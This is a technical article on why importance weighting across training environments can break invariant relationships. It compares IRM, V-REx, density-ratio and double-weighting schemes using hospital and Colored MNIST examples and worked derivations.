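# Why Importance Weighting Across Environments Can Destroy Invariance

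## Environments, covariate shift and what it means for a model to be invariant

A machine learning model that predicts a label from a set of inputs works best when the data it is used on come from the same distribution as its training data. Often they do not, and there are two broad remedies. Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each training example by a factor, so that the weighted training data have the same distribution of inputs as the data the model will be used on. Invariant learning uses training data from several sources and searches for a relationship between inputs and label that is the same in all of them, in the hope that it will also hold in unseen sources. The two can be combined by weighting the sources until their input distributions match and then searching for an invariant relationship. However, *Weighted Risk Invariance* (Wong, Gleason and colleagues, 2024) states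 in a footnote that a model that is invariant on the original data may not be invariant on data weighted in this way. Explaining why requires distinguishing several meanings of "shift" and "invariant".

### Environments

An environment is one source of training data with its own distribution. Wong and colleagues use hospitals as their motivating example, where each hospital has data on its patients' demographics and diagnoses. Smoking directly influences lung cancer, and this link stays the same across hospitals even though the share of smokers can differ a good deal.

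Pooling the data hides this structure. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) gives the example of animal photographs in which cows stand in green pastures 80% of the time in one country and 90% in another. A model trained on the pooled photographs can lower its error by treating a green background as evidence of a cow, but it will misclassify cows on a beach. An analyst who keeps the two countries separate can see that the association between cows and grass varies, which is a reason to distrust it. Shuffling the examples, a routine step in preparing data, removes that information.

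The multi-environment approach has roots in causal inference. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) start from the property that, in a causal model, the distribution of a target variable given all of its direct causes does not change when someone intervenes on other variables. Their procedure searches for sets of variables and keeps every set that passes a statistical test for invariance across environments. It does not require knowing exactly what differed between the environments. In gene-knockout data, for instance, the activity of the gene YMR321C varies more in experiments with interventions than in those without, but the difference is no longer significant given the activity of another gene, YPL273W.

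That property assumes the analyst includes all the direct causes. If one is left out, invariance may fail, as it could in the hospital example. Suppose the smokers at one hospital smoke more heavily, or more of them have worked with asbestos. Then the cancer rate among smokers differs between the hospitals, and "smoker, yes or no" is not an invariant feature. Whether a feature is invariant depends on which other features the analyst includes.

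### The data model

Write x for the inputs, also called covariates, and y for the label. The inputs have two parts. The invariant features, x_inv, are those for which p(y given x_inv) is the same in every environment. The spurious features, x_spu, are those whose relationship to the label changes. Wong and colleagues assume that the distribution in environment e factors as

p_e(x, y) = p_e(x_inv) p(y given x_inv) p_e(x_spu given y)

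The subscript e marks the factors that may change. The first factor is the mix of invariant features, such as the share of smokers. The middle factor, the chance of cancer for a smoker or a non-smoker, has no subscript because it is the same everywhere. The last factor describes how the spurious features depend on the label. Suppose each hospital record also notes whether the patient has an appointment at a chest clinic. One hospital might send nearly every cancer patient there and another only half. The appointment would then help to predict the diagnosis, by an amount that depends on the hospital's referral practices.

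The causal graph is a chain from x_inv to y to x_spu, with arrows from the environment into x_inv and x_spu but not into y. This implies that, within an environment, x_spu is independent of x_inv given the label. A hospital that made chest appointments for smokers regardless of their diagnosis would violate this assumption.

Colored MNIST does fit. Arjovsky and colleagues built this test problem from a standard collection of handwritten digits. The provisional label is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, and a random quarter of the labels are then flipped. Each image is coloured red for label 1 and green for label 0, except that the colour disagrees with the final label 20% of the time in one training environment, 10% in the other, and 90% in the test environment. The shape of the digit is x_inv and the colour is x_spu. No rule that uses shape alone can beat 75% accuracy.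 Ordinary training, which minimises the average loss over the pooled data, gave a network with 87.4% accuracy on the training environments and 17.1% on the test environment, because it mostly classified by colour.

### Covariate shift in all of x, and in x_inv alone

Two distributions differ by covariate shift when p(x) differs between them but p(y given x) stays the same. Statisticians designed importance weighting for this situation. Wong and colleagues use the term invariant covariate shift for a different case, in which p(x_inv) differs between environments but p(y given x_inv) stays the same. They consider this the more realistic assumption for the hospitals. Ordinary covariate shift would require patients with identical records to have the same chance of cancer in every hospital, and the chest-clinic appointment alone violates this requirement.

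The data model shows what happens to p(y given x). Dividing the joint distribution by p_e(x) gives

p_e(y given x) = p(y given x_inv) p_e(x_spu given y) / Σ_y′ p(y′ given x_inv) p_e(x_spu given y′)

where the sum runs over the possible labels y′. The factor p_e(x_inv) appears above and below the line and cancels. So a change in the mix of invariant features, taken alone, leaves p(y given x) where it was, and the environments then differ by ordinary covariate shift. The factor p_e(x_spu given y) does not cancel. When it changes, p_e(y given x) generally changes with it, although p(y given x_inv) has not moved. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, call a change in p(y given x) concept shift, and they allow for it to occur together with covariate shift.

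*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces the coloured-digits problem to two bits, one for the digit's class and one for its colour, so that Bayes' rule gives every conditional probability. For a digit from 5 to 9, the odds of label 1 are 3 to 1. Red multiplies those odds by 4 (0.8/0.2) in the first training environment, by 9 in the second and by 1/9 in the test environment.

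| Environment | p(y = 1) given a digit from 5 to 9 | ... and red | ... and green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, colour wrong 20% of the time | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Training, colour wrong 10% of the time | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Test, colour wrong 90% of the time | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.96 |

The constant column shows the invariant relationship. The other two columns show p_e(y given x), and weighting the inputs cannot make them equal, because weights that depend only on x do not change p_e(y given x) in any environment.

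Exceptions occur when x_spu adds no information about y beyond what x_inv provides. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) calls invariant features fully informative when y is independent of the rest of x given x_inv, and partially informative otherwise. In the fully informative case, p_e(y given x) equals p(y given x_inv) and is the same in every environment. Under the data model above, this happens when x_inv determines the label or when the spurious features do not depend on the label.

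How common the exception is depends on where the labels come from. Ahuja and colleagues argue that most data sets with human labels are fully informative, since the annotator looks at the digit or the animal and ignores the background. Arjovsky and colleagues say much the same, but also mention an X-ray labeled with the result of a biopsy. That label does not come from the image, and the image can leave it uncertain. Most medical prediction, including the hospital example, is of this kind.

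### Three notions of invariance

Conditional invariance is a property of the data and the chosen features. It holds when the distribution of y given those features is the same in every environment. A weaker version requires only that the mean of y given the features be the same. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example where the two versions differ. Let x_1 be random with variance σ², let y be x_1 plus noise of variance σ², and let x_2 be y plus noise of variance 1. The environments differ in σ². A regression of y on x_1 has coefficient 1 for every σ², so the mean of y given x_1 is invariant, but the spread of y around that mean changes with σ². A regression on both inputs puts weight σ²/(σ² + 1) on x_2, which is 0.91 when σ² is 10 and 0.95 when it is 20. The data model of Wong and colleagues excludes this example because it holds the whole distribution p(y given x_inv) fixed. For a binary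 label the two versions are equivalent, because the mean determines the distribution.

In invariant risk minimization (IRM), Arjovsky and colleagues look for a representation of the inputs, a function Φ(x), such that a single predictor built on Φ(x) is optimal in every environment. Among the pairs of representation and predictor that satisfy this condition, IRM picks the one with the lowest total loss over the training environments. It needs this second step because uninformative models can also be invariant. A representation that discards all the inputs is invariant whenever the average label is the same in every environment, and Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, note that a model with random outputs also passes an invariance test.

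For the squared loss and the logistic loss, the best prediction is the conditional mean of y, so the IRM condition holds exactly when the mean of y given Φ(x) is equal across environments at every value of Φ(x) they share. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) states this as a conditional independence, which in this setting means that the label is independent of the environment given Φ(x). The restriction to shared values matters in practice because a hospital with no smokers, for example, has no data for testing claims about them.

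Conditional invariance and the IRM condition, which many authors therefore treat as the same, differ if the loss is the plain error rate, because a predictor can then be optimal in every environment while the underlying label probabilities change. They also differ when the predictor on top of Φ(x) has to be linear, as it does in IRMv1, the version of IRM used in practice. IRMv1 multiplies the model's output by a dummy factor of 1 and penalises the squared gradient of each environment's loss with respect to that factor, so the penalty is zero when a small rescaling of the output would not reduce the loss in any environment. This is a weaker requirement, and in one of the two-bit problems of Kamath and colleagues, the best predictor that meets it relies on colour more than the one from ordinary training. In an environment with the colours reversed, its loss is 0.38, against 0.28 for ordinary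 training and 0.18 for the invariant predictor.

A model is risk invariant when its expected loss, or risk, is the same in every environment. Risk extrapolation (REx), the method of Krueger and colleagues, is based on this idea. Their simpler variant, V-REx, adds the variance of the training risks, times a constant, to the sum of those risks. The reasoning is that a model that uses colour will do better where colour is more reliable, so unequal risks are a symptom of reliance on something spurious. Krueger and colleagues also prove that equal risks can suffice to recover the causal mechanism behind y, provided the environments come from enough different interventions on the inputs and the irreducible error is the same at every x (homoskedasticity).

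That condition carries a lot of weight. Take a predictor f that uses only x_inv, and let r(x_inv) be its expected loss on cases with that value of x_inv. Since p(y given x_inv) is fixed, r is the same function in every environment, and the risk is

R_e(f) = Σ p_e(x_inv) r(x_inv)

with the sum over the values of x_inv. The risk is an average of fixed errors with weights that vary by environment. If r is constant, the weights make no difference. If it is not, some shift in x_inv will change the risk. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) proves a result of the same form for squared error: a predictor's risk survives every reweighting that depends on its own prediction exactly when its error is constant along the prediction. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) likewise confines risk invariance to a special linear model with additive shifts. Krueger and colleagues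 are open about the weakness. Their method cannot tell a model that has learned too little from data that are noisy by nature, and it does poorly when some environments are harder than others.

### Easy cases and hard cases

A small example separates the notions. Let x_inv consist of a cue, which points to label 0 or label 1 equally often, and a difficulty, which is either easy or hard. The label agrees with the cue in 95% of easy cases and 75% of hard ones, in every environment. Environment A has 80% easy cases and environment B has 20%. The best prediction from x_inv is to follow the cue, and its error rates are

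A: 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 25% = 9%

B: 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 25% = 21%

This predictor satisfies conditional invariance by construction. It also satisfies the IRM condition, because no other predictor based on x_inv does better in either environment. It does not satisfy risk invariance, because its error rates in the two environments differ by 12 percentage points. The risks also differ under squared error, where a model that outputs the correct probabilities has risks of 0.0755 and 0.1595.

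This works only if difficulty is among the invariant features. Given the cue alone, the label agrees with it 91% of the time in A and 79% in B, so a representation that drops difficulty is not conditionally invariant. Following the cue is still optimal in both environments under the plain error rate, which shows the difference between conditional invariance and the IRM condition mentioned above.

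Now add a colour that matches the label in 86% of cases in A and 84% in B.

| Prediction from | Error in A | Error in B | Average error | Same p(y given the features) in A and B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue and difficulty | 9% | 21% | 15% | Yes |
| Colour | 14% | 16% | 15% | No |

The two predictors have equal average errors, so V-REx ranks them only by the variance of their risks. The variance is 0.0036 for the invariant predictor and 0.0001 for the one that follows colour, so V-REx selects the colour predictor. In a further environment where colour matches the label only 10% of the time, the colour predictor is wrong on 90% of cases, while the invariant predictor is never wrong on more than 25%, however many hard cases there are. Wong and colleagues also found that V-REx favours colour when they computed its penalty on simplified coloured digits, where the label noise depends on the digit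 and the mix of digits depends on the environment.

IRM can have this problem too, because it also adds up risks when it chooses among invariant predictors. Kamath and colleagues construct a family of environments with two invariant predictors, each based on a different feature that takes the values −1, 0 and 1. A value of 0 gives no information about the label. The first feature has the same share of zeros in every environment, and its predictor always has a loss of 0.47. The second has fewer zeros in the training environments but more in some of the unseen ones. IRM selects the second predictor because its training loss is lower, but its worst-case loss is higher.

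The reason to reweight is that the risks in all of these examples are averages over different mixes of cases. Suppose every easy case in B counts four times and every hard case counts a quarter. Easy cases then make up 80% of the total weight, as they do in A, and the invariant predictor's weighted error in B is 9%, the same as in A. These weights depend only on difficulty, which is part of x_inv. With real data, however, the invariant features are unknown, since finding them is the goal, and the classical method computes its weights as density ratios over all of x, including colour.

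## Importance weighting and the general weighting framework

The weights that gave environment B the same share of easy cases as environment A are an instance of a general method. Shimodaira (2000) developed it in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* for settings such as sample surveys, where the observed inputs follow a different distribution from those in the population. In the usual machine learning version, the training data come from a source distribution, p_tr, and the model has to perform well on a target distribution, p_te. The analyst has inputs and labels from the source but only inputs from the target.

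### From the target loss to a weighted source loss

Take a model f and a loss ℓ(f(x), y). By definition, the expected loss on the target is

E_te[ℓ(f(x), y)] = Σ p_te(x) p_te(y given x) ℓ(f(x), y)

where the sum runs over all values of x and y. The analyst cannot estimate this directly without target labels. The first premise is that p(y given x) is the same in both distributions, which is the covariate shift assumption. It allows the source's conditional distribution to replace the target's:

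= Σ p_te(x) p_tr(y given x) ℓ(f(x), y)

The next step is to multiply and divide by p_tr(x):

= Σ p_tr(x) (p_te(x) / p_tr(x)) p_tr(y given x) ℓ(f(x), y)

This step needs a second premise, that p_tr(x) is positive wherever p_te(x) is. In other words, the support of the source (the set of inputs that can occur in it) must contain the support of the target. If the target hospital treats children and the source hospital does not, no weights on the source patients can make up for the missing children. Finally, p_tr(x) p_tr(y given x) is the joint distribution of the source, so the sum is an expectation over source data:

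= E_tr[w(x) ℓ(f(x), y)], where w(x) = p_te(x) / p_tr(x)

The ratio w(x) is the importance weight. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) gives the same calculation in the opposite direction, from the weighted source loss to the target loss. The calculation doesn't depend on the form of f or ℓ, so the same weights work for every model. With exact weights, the average of w(x) ℓ(f(x), y) over a source sample is an unbiased estimate of the target loss of any fixed model.

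As an example, suppose the only covariate is age, in three bands. At the source hospital 50% of patients are under 50, 40% are between 50 and 70, and 10% are over 70. At the target hospital the shares are 10%, 40% and 50%. A model misdiagnoses 10%, 20% and 40% of patients in the three bands, at both hospitals. Its overall error is 17% at the source and 29% at the target. The importance weights are 0.2, 1 and 5, and the weighted source error is

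0.5 × 0.2 × 10% + 0.4 × 1 × 20% + 0.1 × 5 × 40% = 29%

Weighting does not always change which model is best. Suppose 2%, 10% and 30% of patients in the three bands have the disease. A model that must give all patients the same probability should predict 8% at the source hospital and 19.2% at the target, so weighting changes the best prediction considerably. A model with a separate probability for each band should predict 2%, 10% and 30% under any positive weights. Shimodaira proved more generally that, for large samples, the density ratio is the optimal weight when the model family does not contain the true model, and equal weights are optimal when it does. For moderate samples, the best choice lies between the two.

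### What large weights cost

Equal weights work better in the second case because unequal weights use the data less efficiently. A source sample of 1,000 patients contains about 100 who are over 70, and in the example these 100 carry half of the total weight, so the estimate of the target error depends heavily on them.

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, analyse this cost. The weights average 1 over the source distribution, and their variance is d_2 − 1, where

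d_2 = Σ p_te(x)² / p_tr(x)

This quantity is 1 when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. In the example it is 0.02 + 0.4 + 2.5 = 2.92. Dividing the sample size by d_2 gives a common approximation to the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise average. Here the 1,000 source patients have an effective sample size of about 342.

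For a fixed model and a loss between 0 and 1, Cortes and colleagues use Bernstein's inequality to show that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

target loss ≤ weighted source loss + 2M log(1/δ) / (3n) + √(2 d_2 log(1/δ) / n)

where n is the number of source examples and M is the largest weight. M affects only the term that shrinks like 1/n, while d_2 controls the term that shrinks more slowly, like 1/√n. A simpler bound from Hoeffding's inequality has M in the slow term. With 1,000 patients and δ = 0.05, the margin in the example is 0.14 by Bernstein's inequality and 0.21 by Hoeffding's. If all the weights were 1, the Bernstein margin would be 0.08.

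Cortes and colleagues also show that the error in the weighted loss, not just the bound on it, can grow with d_2. If the set of candidate models includes one that is always wrong and the weights vary enough, then with some fixed probability the weighted loss of at least one model differs from its true loss by at least √((d_2 − 1)/(4n)).

Weights can also be unbounded. For example, the source might be a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the target a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation 10. The source covers the centre of the target, but the most extreme point in a source sample of size n lies about √(2 log n) from the mean and has a weight of order n^0.99. A few outlying points therefore dominate the fit, however large the sample is. For normal distributions, d_2 is finite only if the source's standard deviation is more than about 0.71 times the target's.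 In a simulated classification problem built from normal distributions, importance weighting worked well when the source's standard deviation was 0.75 times the target's. When it was 0.3 times the target's, the error was still close to 50% with 5,000 training examples. If d_2 is finite but the weights are unbounded, Cortes and colleagues can still guarantee convergence, but at a rate of n^(−3/8) instead of n^(−1/2).

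d_2 can also grow with the number of covariates. When the covariates are independent of each other in both distributions, d_2 for the whole input is the product of the individual covariates' values. If each has a d_2 of only 1.2, ten covariates give 6.2 and fifty give about 9,100, which makes a million source examples worth about 110. Autenrieth, van Dyk and colleagues (2021) also warn in *Stratified Learning* that the variance may rise sharply with dimension. Adding covariates to the weights can therefore greatly reduce the effective sample size, even when both premises hold.

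The usual response is to make the weights less extreme. Many practitioners cap them at some maximum. Cortes and colleagues tried this on their simulated problem and saw no change until they capped the largest 1% of the weights, which made the results worse. They had more success replacing each weight with the average weight in its quantile. Kimura and Hino describe two smoother alternatives. One raises the ratio to a power λ between 0 and 1. The other uses the relative ratio

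p_te(x) / ((1 − λ) p_tr(x) + λ p_te(x))

which cannot exceed 1/λ. With λ = 1/2, the weight of 5 for patients over 70 falls to 2.2 under the first and 1.7 under the second. All of these methods accept some bias in return for lower variance, because the weighted source loss no longer equals the target loss.

### Weighting both distributions

It is possible to shrink the source weights and keep an exact equality, if the target gets weights as well. Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu (2023), in *Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation*, put a weight α(x) on the target and a weight β(x) on the source, subject to

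α(x) p_te(x) = β(x) p_tr(x) for every x

Then, as long as p(y given x) is the same in both distributions,

E_te[α(x) ℓ(f(x), y)] = Σ α(x) p_te(x) p(y given x) ℓ(f(x), y)

= Σ β(x) p_tr(x) p(y given x) ℓ(f(x), y) = E_tr[β(x) ℓ(f(x), y)]

There are many such pairs. Setting α = 1 gives β = p_te/p_tr, which is importance weighting. Setting β = 1 instead gives α = p_tr/p_te. Segovia-Martín and colleagues call methods of this second type robust, because they come from distributionally robust learning. These methods make less confident predictions for target cases that are rare in the source. They require the target's support to contain the source's, which is the reverse of the condition for importance weighting.

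Density weighting, which Wong and colleagues adopt, sets α = p_tr and β = p_te, so each distribution is weighted by the other's density. This involves no division, so neither support has to contain the other, and inputs that occur in only one distribution get a weight of zero.

Truncated weights are a compromise with an adjustable constant C:

α(x) = min(C p_tr(x)/p_te(x), 1) and β(x) = min(p_te(x)/p_tr(x), C)

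Both α p_te and β p_tr then equal the smaller of p_te and C p_tr. Where the density ratio is below C, this is ordinary importance weighting. Where the ratio is above C, the source weight stays at C and the target weight drops below 1 to compensate. A plain cap on the importance weights would not adjust the target weight. If C is at least the largest ratio, the truncation has no effect.

The table below applies the four schemes to the age example, with 1,000 patients from each hospital. Weights are listed in order of age. The errors are weighted sums divided by the total weight. The effective sample sizes use the earlier approximation, adjusted for weights that do not average 1.

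| Weighting | Source weights β | Target weights α | Error on both sides | Effective source sample | Effective target sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | 0.2, 1, 5 | 1, 1, 1 | 29% | 342 | 1,000 |
| Robust | 1, 1, 1 | 5, 1, 0.2 | 17% | 1,000 | 342 |
| Density | 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 21.9% | 719 | 719 |
| Truncated, C = 1 | 0.2, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0.2 | 21.7% | 692 | 692 |

Only importance weighting estimates the error at the target hospital. The other schemes give the error for a different mix of patients. Density weighting, for example, puts 62% of the weight on patients aged 50 to 70, the age range that is common at both hospitals. This is a drawback for predicting performance at the target, but it matters much less for comparing two environments, since any mix works as long as it is the same in both. Invariant learning compares environments and has labels from all of them,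 so the analyst can compute both weighted losses and check whether they agree.

Segovia-Martín and colleagues have no target labels, so they use α differently. They choose the classifier with the lowest worst-case loss over a set of distributions consistent with the weighted source data. α(x) scales the evidence in the classifier's formula for the label probabilities, which become equal as α(x) approaches zero. Lowering C therefore gives more stable estimates but confines confident predictions to a smaller region.

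They prove that with C = B/√D, where B is the largest density ratio, the method's effective sample size is D times that of importance weighting. This result concerns a Hoeffding-type bound, which depends on the largest weight, and the actual gain in precision can be much smaller. In the age example B is 5, so C = 1 corresponds to D = 25, yet the effective source sample only about doubles, from 342 to 692. The bound also measures the loss relative to the best achievable with perfectly estimated averages, and that benchmark depends on α.

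Segovia-Martín and colleagues compared methods on 21 classification problems with covariate shift. The largest differences were on five problems of sorting newsgroup posts by topic, where the error was 11% to 22% with double weighting and 34% to 41% with kernel mean matching, a standard way to estimate importance weights. On the other 16 problems, the gains from double weighting were mostly small, and a method based on the relative ratio did as well or better on seven of them.

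Wong and colleagues apply the Bernstein argument to general pairs α and β, and conclude that density weights have an advantage because they tend to have a lower maximum and variance than density ratios. Part of this advantage comes from scale. In the age example, the largest weight is 0.5 for density weighting and 5 for importance weighting, but the weighted error before division by the total weight is also smaller, at 5.7% rather than 29%. Effective sample size, which accounts for scale, is still higher for density weighting here. It would not be if the two hospitals had the same patient mix. Importance weights would then all be 1, while density weights would still be larger for the common age bands. If both hospitals had the target hospital's age mix, density weighting would give 1,000 patients an effective sample size of 928. Wong and colleagues call the comparison exploratory, since it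 takes the model as fixed and the weights as known.

### Estimating the ratio

In practice the weights are unknown. Most methods estimate the ratio p_te/p_tr directly, because estimating p_te and p_tr separately and then dividing magnifies the errors, particularly where p_tr is small.

Kernel mean matching looks for source weights that make the weighted source sample resemble the target sample. Matching the average of x is not enough, since two distributions with the same mean can differ in many other ways. The method instead maps each input to a long, possibly infinite, list of features K(x) and chooses the weights β_i to minimise

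‖ (1/n) Σ β_i K(x_i) − (1/t) Σ K(x′_j) ‖²

where the x_i are the n source inputs and the x′_j are the t target inputs. Constraints keep each weight between 0 and B and their average close to 1. For a suitable kernel, equality of the two averages in the full distributions implies that the weighted source distribution equals the target distribution. The double-weighted version of Segovia-Martín and colleagues adds a weight between 0 and 1 for each target input and lowers the ceiling on β_i to B/√D.

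Another approach is to train a classifier to tell the two samples apart. Pool the inputs, mark each one as source or target, and let s(x) be the probability that an input x comes from the source. With n source inputs and t target inputs, Bayes' rule gives

s(x) = n p_tr(x) / (n p_tr(x) + t p_te(x))

and therefore

w(x) = (n/t) × (1 − s(x)) / s(x)

In the age example, a sample of 1,000 patients from each hospital would include 100 patients over 70 from the source and 500 from the target. For this group s(x) is 1/6, which gives the correct weight of 5. *Discriminative Learning Under Covariate Shift* (Bickel, Brückner and Scheffer, 2009) presents a method of this kind, which models neither distribution explicitly.

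When s(x) is close to zero, small errors in estimating it can change the weights greatly. With samples of equal size, an estimate of 0.02 gives a weight of 49, and an estimate of 0.01 gives 99. Autenrieth and colleagues avoid these weights by using the estimated s(x) only to sort the data into five groups. They then train a separate model within each group, where source and target inputs should be approximately alike.

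The kernel and the classifier both normally take the whole input x, including every covariate. Autenrieth and colleagues give a good reason for this under covariate shift. The assumption that p(y given x) is the same in both samples requires that there be no unobserved confounders, so they include all potential confounders when they estimate s(x). An omitted cause can break this assumption, just as it can break invariance.

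The same advice brings the spurious features into the weights. A classifier trained to predict which hospital a record came from will use anything that differs between the hospitals, including how often patients have an appointment at a chest clinic. Kernel mean matching would also choose weights to equalise the share of patients with such appointments. Neither method uses the labels, so neither can separate x_inv from x_spu.

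### Badly estimated and unbounded ratios

Errors in the estimated ratio carry over to the model. Kato, Matsui and Inokuchi (2024), in *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation*, point out that flexible estimators of the ratio typically converge more slowly than 1/√n, and that the resulting bias can slow the convergence of a regression model that would otherwise reach that rate. Their method fills in the missing target labels with predictions from a second model, g(x), then uses the weighted source data to correct for the errors in g. The final estimate is "doubly robust", meaning it is consistent if either the ratio estimate or g is consistent. However, g learns from source labels and makes predictions for target inputs, so the method also assumes that p(y given x) is the same in source and target.

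Unbounded ratios are a separate difficulty. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), much of the existing theory assumes that the ratio is either bounded or unbounded but known exactly. The paper gives an example with a source uniform between 0 and 1 and a target with density −log(x), so the ratio goes to infinity as x approaches 0. This case is much milder than the one with the two normal distributions. Its d_2 is 2, so weighting halves the effective sample size.

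Their method first estimates the relative ratio, which suits kernel methods because both the ratio and the functions they use are bounded. It then truncates the estimate slightly below its maximum of 1/λ, because converting it back to the ordinary ratio, the final step, is very sensitive near that maximum. With λ = 1/2, a relative ratio of 1.98 corresponds to a weight of 99, and 1.99 corresponds to 199. As the sample grows, the analyst can raise the threshold and allow larger weights.

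Liu and colleagues prove that estimates of both the ratio and the resulting regression converge under smoothness conditions, provided the weights have a finite moment of some order greater than two. This moment condition covers bounded ratios and several weaker conditions that other researchers used between 2023 and 2025. The regression's convergence rate is optimal or nearly so if there is enough unlabelled data, and more unlabelled data extends the range of problems for which this holds. The result gives importance weighting stronger theoretical support when the ratio is unbounded and must be estimated from data, but the moment condition still excludes cases like the two normal distributions, where even the second moment of the weights is infinite.

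### The premise that no choice of weights removes

Double weighting dispenses with the support condition, and better estimators reduce the errors in the ratio. The premise that p(y given x) is the same in both distributions remains. To see this, let r_te(x) and r_tr(x) be the model's expected loss at a given x in the target and in the source. For any weights that satisfy α p_te = β p_tr, the two weighted losses differ by

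E_te[α(x) ℓ(f(x), y)] − E_tr[β(x) ℓ(f(x), y)] = Σ α(x) p_te(x) (r_te(x) − r_tr(x))

If p(y given x) is the same in both environments, every term in the sum is zero. If it is not, the weights only determine how much each difference counts. The sum is then zero only if positive and negative terms happen to cancel, or if the weights are zero wherever the two expected losses differ, which could mean discarding most of the data.

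Researchers disagree about when the premise is reasonable. Liu and colleagues use hospitals as an example of covariate shift, where patient demographics differ but the relationship between symptoms and disease stays the same. Wong and colleagues prefer the weaker premise about x_inv alone for hospitals. Importance weighting is usually done without target labels, and the analyst then cannot tell from the data whether the stronger premise holds. If labels are available from several environments, the analyst can compare p(y given x) directly, at least for inputs that occur in more than one of them.

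## How matching the covariates changes an invariant relationship

Wong and colleagues warn in a two-sentence footnote that matching the covariates can destroy invariance. They say simple examples make this easy to see, but give neither an example nor a proof. The proof takes only a few lines of probability, and it also shows how much the relationship changes and which part of the weight causes the change.

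Suppose an analyst has two environments that follow the data model and reweights environment 2 until its inputs have the same distribution as those of environment 1. Before reweighting, p(y given x_inv) is the same in both environments by assumption. We also assume that p(y given x) differs between them, as it generally does when the spurious features depend on the label in different ways, and that the weights are a function of all the covariates. To avoid problems of support, we assume that every input that occurs in environment 1 also occurs in environment 2.

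### What the matched data contain

The naive importance weight is w(x) = p_1(x)/p_2(x). Multiplying the joint distribution of environment 2 by this weight gives

q(x, y) = w(x) p_2(x) p_2(y given x) = p_1(x) p_2(y given x)

So the matched data have the input distribution of environment 1 and the input-label relationship of environment 2. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* gives a general result for this step. If the weights depend only on a certain set of covariates, reweighting preserves the distribution of y given that set or any larger set containing it. Naive weights depend on all of x, so the result guarantees only that p_2(y given x) is preserved. It does not apply to the distribution of y given the invariant features, because they are a smaller set.

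To find the relationship between the label and x_inv in the matched data, average over the spurious features:

q(y given x_inv) = Σ p_1(x_spu given x_inv) p_2(y given x)

where the sum runs over the values of x_spu. In the original data, the same average gives the invariant relationship in either environment:

p(y given x_inv) = Σ p_1(x_spu given x_inv) p_1(y given x) = Σ p_2(x_spu given x_inv) p_2(y given x)

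Subtracting the version for environment 1 gives the gap:

q(y given x_inv) − p(y given x_inv) = Σ p_1(x_spu given x_inv) [p_2(y given x) − p_1(y given x)]

The two versions of p(y given x_inv) also explain why the original relationship was invariant. Environments differ in how common each spurious value is and in how that value relates to the label. Under the data model, these two differences exactly offset each other in the average over x_spu. Matching replaces environment 2's frequencies with those of environment 1 but keeps environment 2's relationship between the spurious value and the label, so the differences no longer offset each other.

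In the hospital example, suppose that hospital 1 refers 95% of its cancer patients to the chest clinic, hospital 2 refers 50%, and both refer 5% of their other patients. Appointments are then more common among smokers at hospital 1 than at hospital 2. Matching therefore gives extra weight to hospital 2's smokers with appointments, who have cancer more often than its other smokers. If 10% of smokers at each hospital have cancer, the weighted rate among smokers at hospital 2 is 12%. Hospital 1 keeps its original data and its rate of 10%, so smoking status is no longer an invariant feature.

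The footnote concerns an invariant model. Wong and colleagues note that a model f is usually defined as invariant if the mean of y given the prediction f(x) is the same in every environment. This is coarser than invariance given x_inv, because many values of x_inv can share one prediction and their gaps might cancel. The gaps cannot cancel when the label is binary, because under the data model x_inv enters the formula for q(y given x_inv) only through p(y given x_inv), so all cases with the same invariant prediction have the same gap. Wherever that gap is not zero, the best prediction from x_inv also fails the usual definition.

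### An identity for any weight

The gap formula is specific to the naive weight. A more general result holds for any non-negative weight w(x), whatever its purpose. Let Z be the average weight in environment 2, and let E stand for an expectation in environment 2 before weighting. Summing the weighted distribution over x_spu gives

q(x_inv, y) = Σ w(x) p_2(x, y) / Z = p_2(x_inv, y) E[w given x_inv, y] / Z

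Summing this over y as well gives

q(x_inv) = p_2(x_inv) E[w given x_inv] / Z

Dividing the first line by the second, and using the fact that p_2(y given x_inv) is the invariant p(y given x_inv), yields

q(y given x_inv) = p(y given x_inv) E[w given x_inv, y] / E[w given x_inv]

Weighting therefore makes a label more likely at a given x_inv if the average weight of cases with that label is above the average for all cases with that x_inv, and less likely if it is below. The weighted relationship at that x_inv equals the original one exactly when the average weight is the same for every label that can occur there. If E[w given x_inv, y] does not depend on y, it equals E[w given x_inv], so the fraction is 1. Conversely, if the fraction is 1 for every label that can occur, then E[w given x_inv, y] equals E[w given x_inv] for all of them.

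For the mean of the label, the identity becomes

E_q[y given x_inv] − E[y given x_inv] = Cov(w, y given x_inv) / E[w given x_inv]

Among cases with the same x_inv, weighting shifts the mean label by the covariance between weight and label, divided by the average weight. Since a covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, the size of the shift is at most the label's standard deviation times the weights' standard deviation divided by their mean, all computed within that group. Very unequal weights can therefore allow a large bias, in addition to reducing the effective sample size.

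Survey statisticians have long known the same identity in another form. *Bayesian Approach to Handling Informative Sampling* presents it as a formula for how an outcome's distribution differs between a sample and the population, and credits it to Pfeffermann and colleagues (1998). Morikawa, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Coherent and robust Bayesian inference under informative sampling via sample-level weight models*, derive it from Bayes' rule by multiplying the population's p(y given x) by the probability of including someone with those values of x and y, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. They call a sampling design informative if the chance of inclusion still depends on the outcome after accounting for the covariates in the model.

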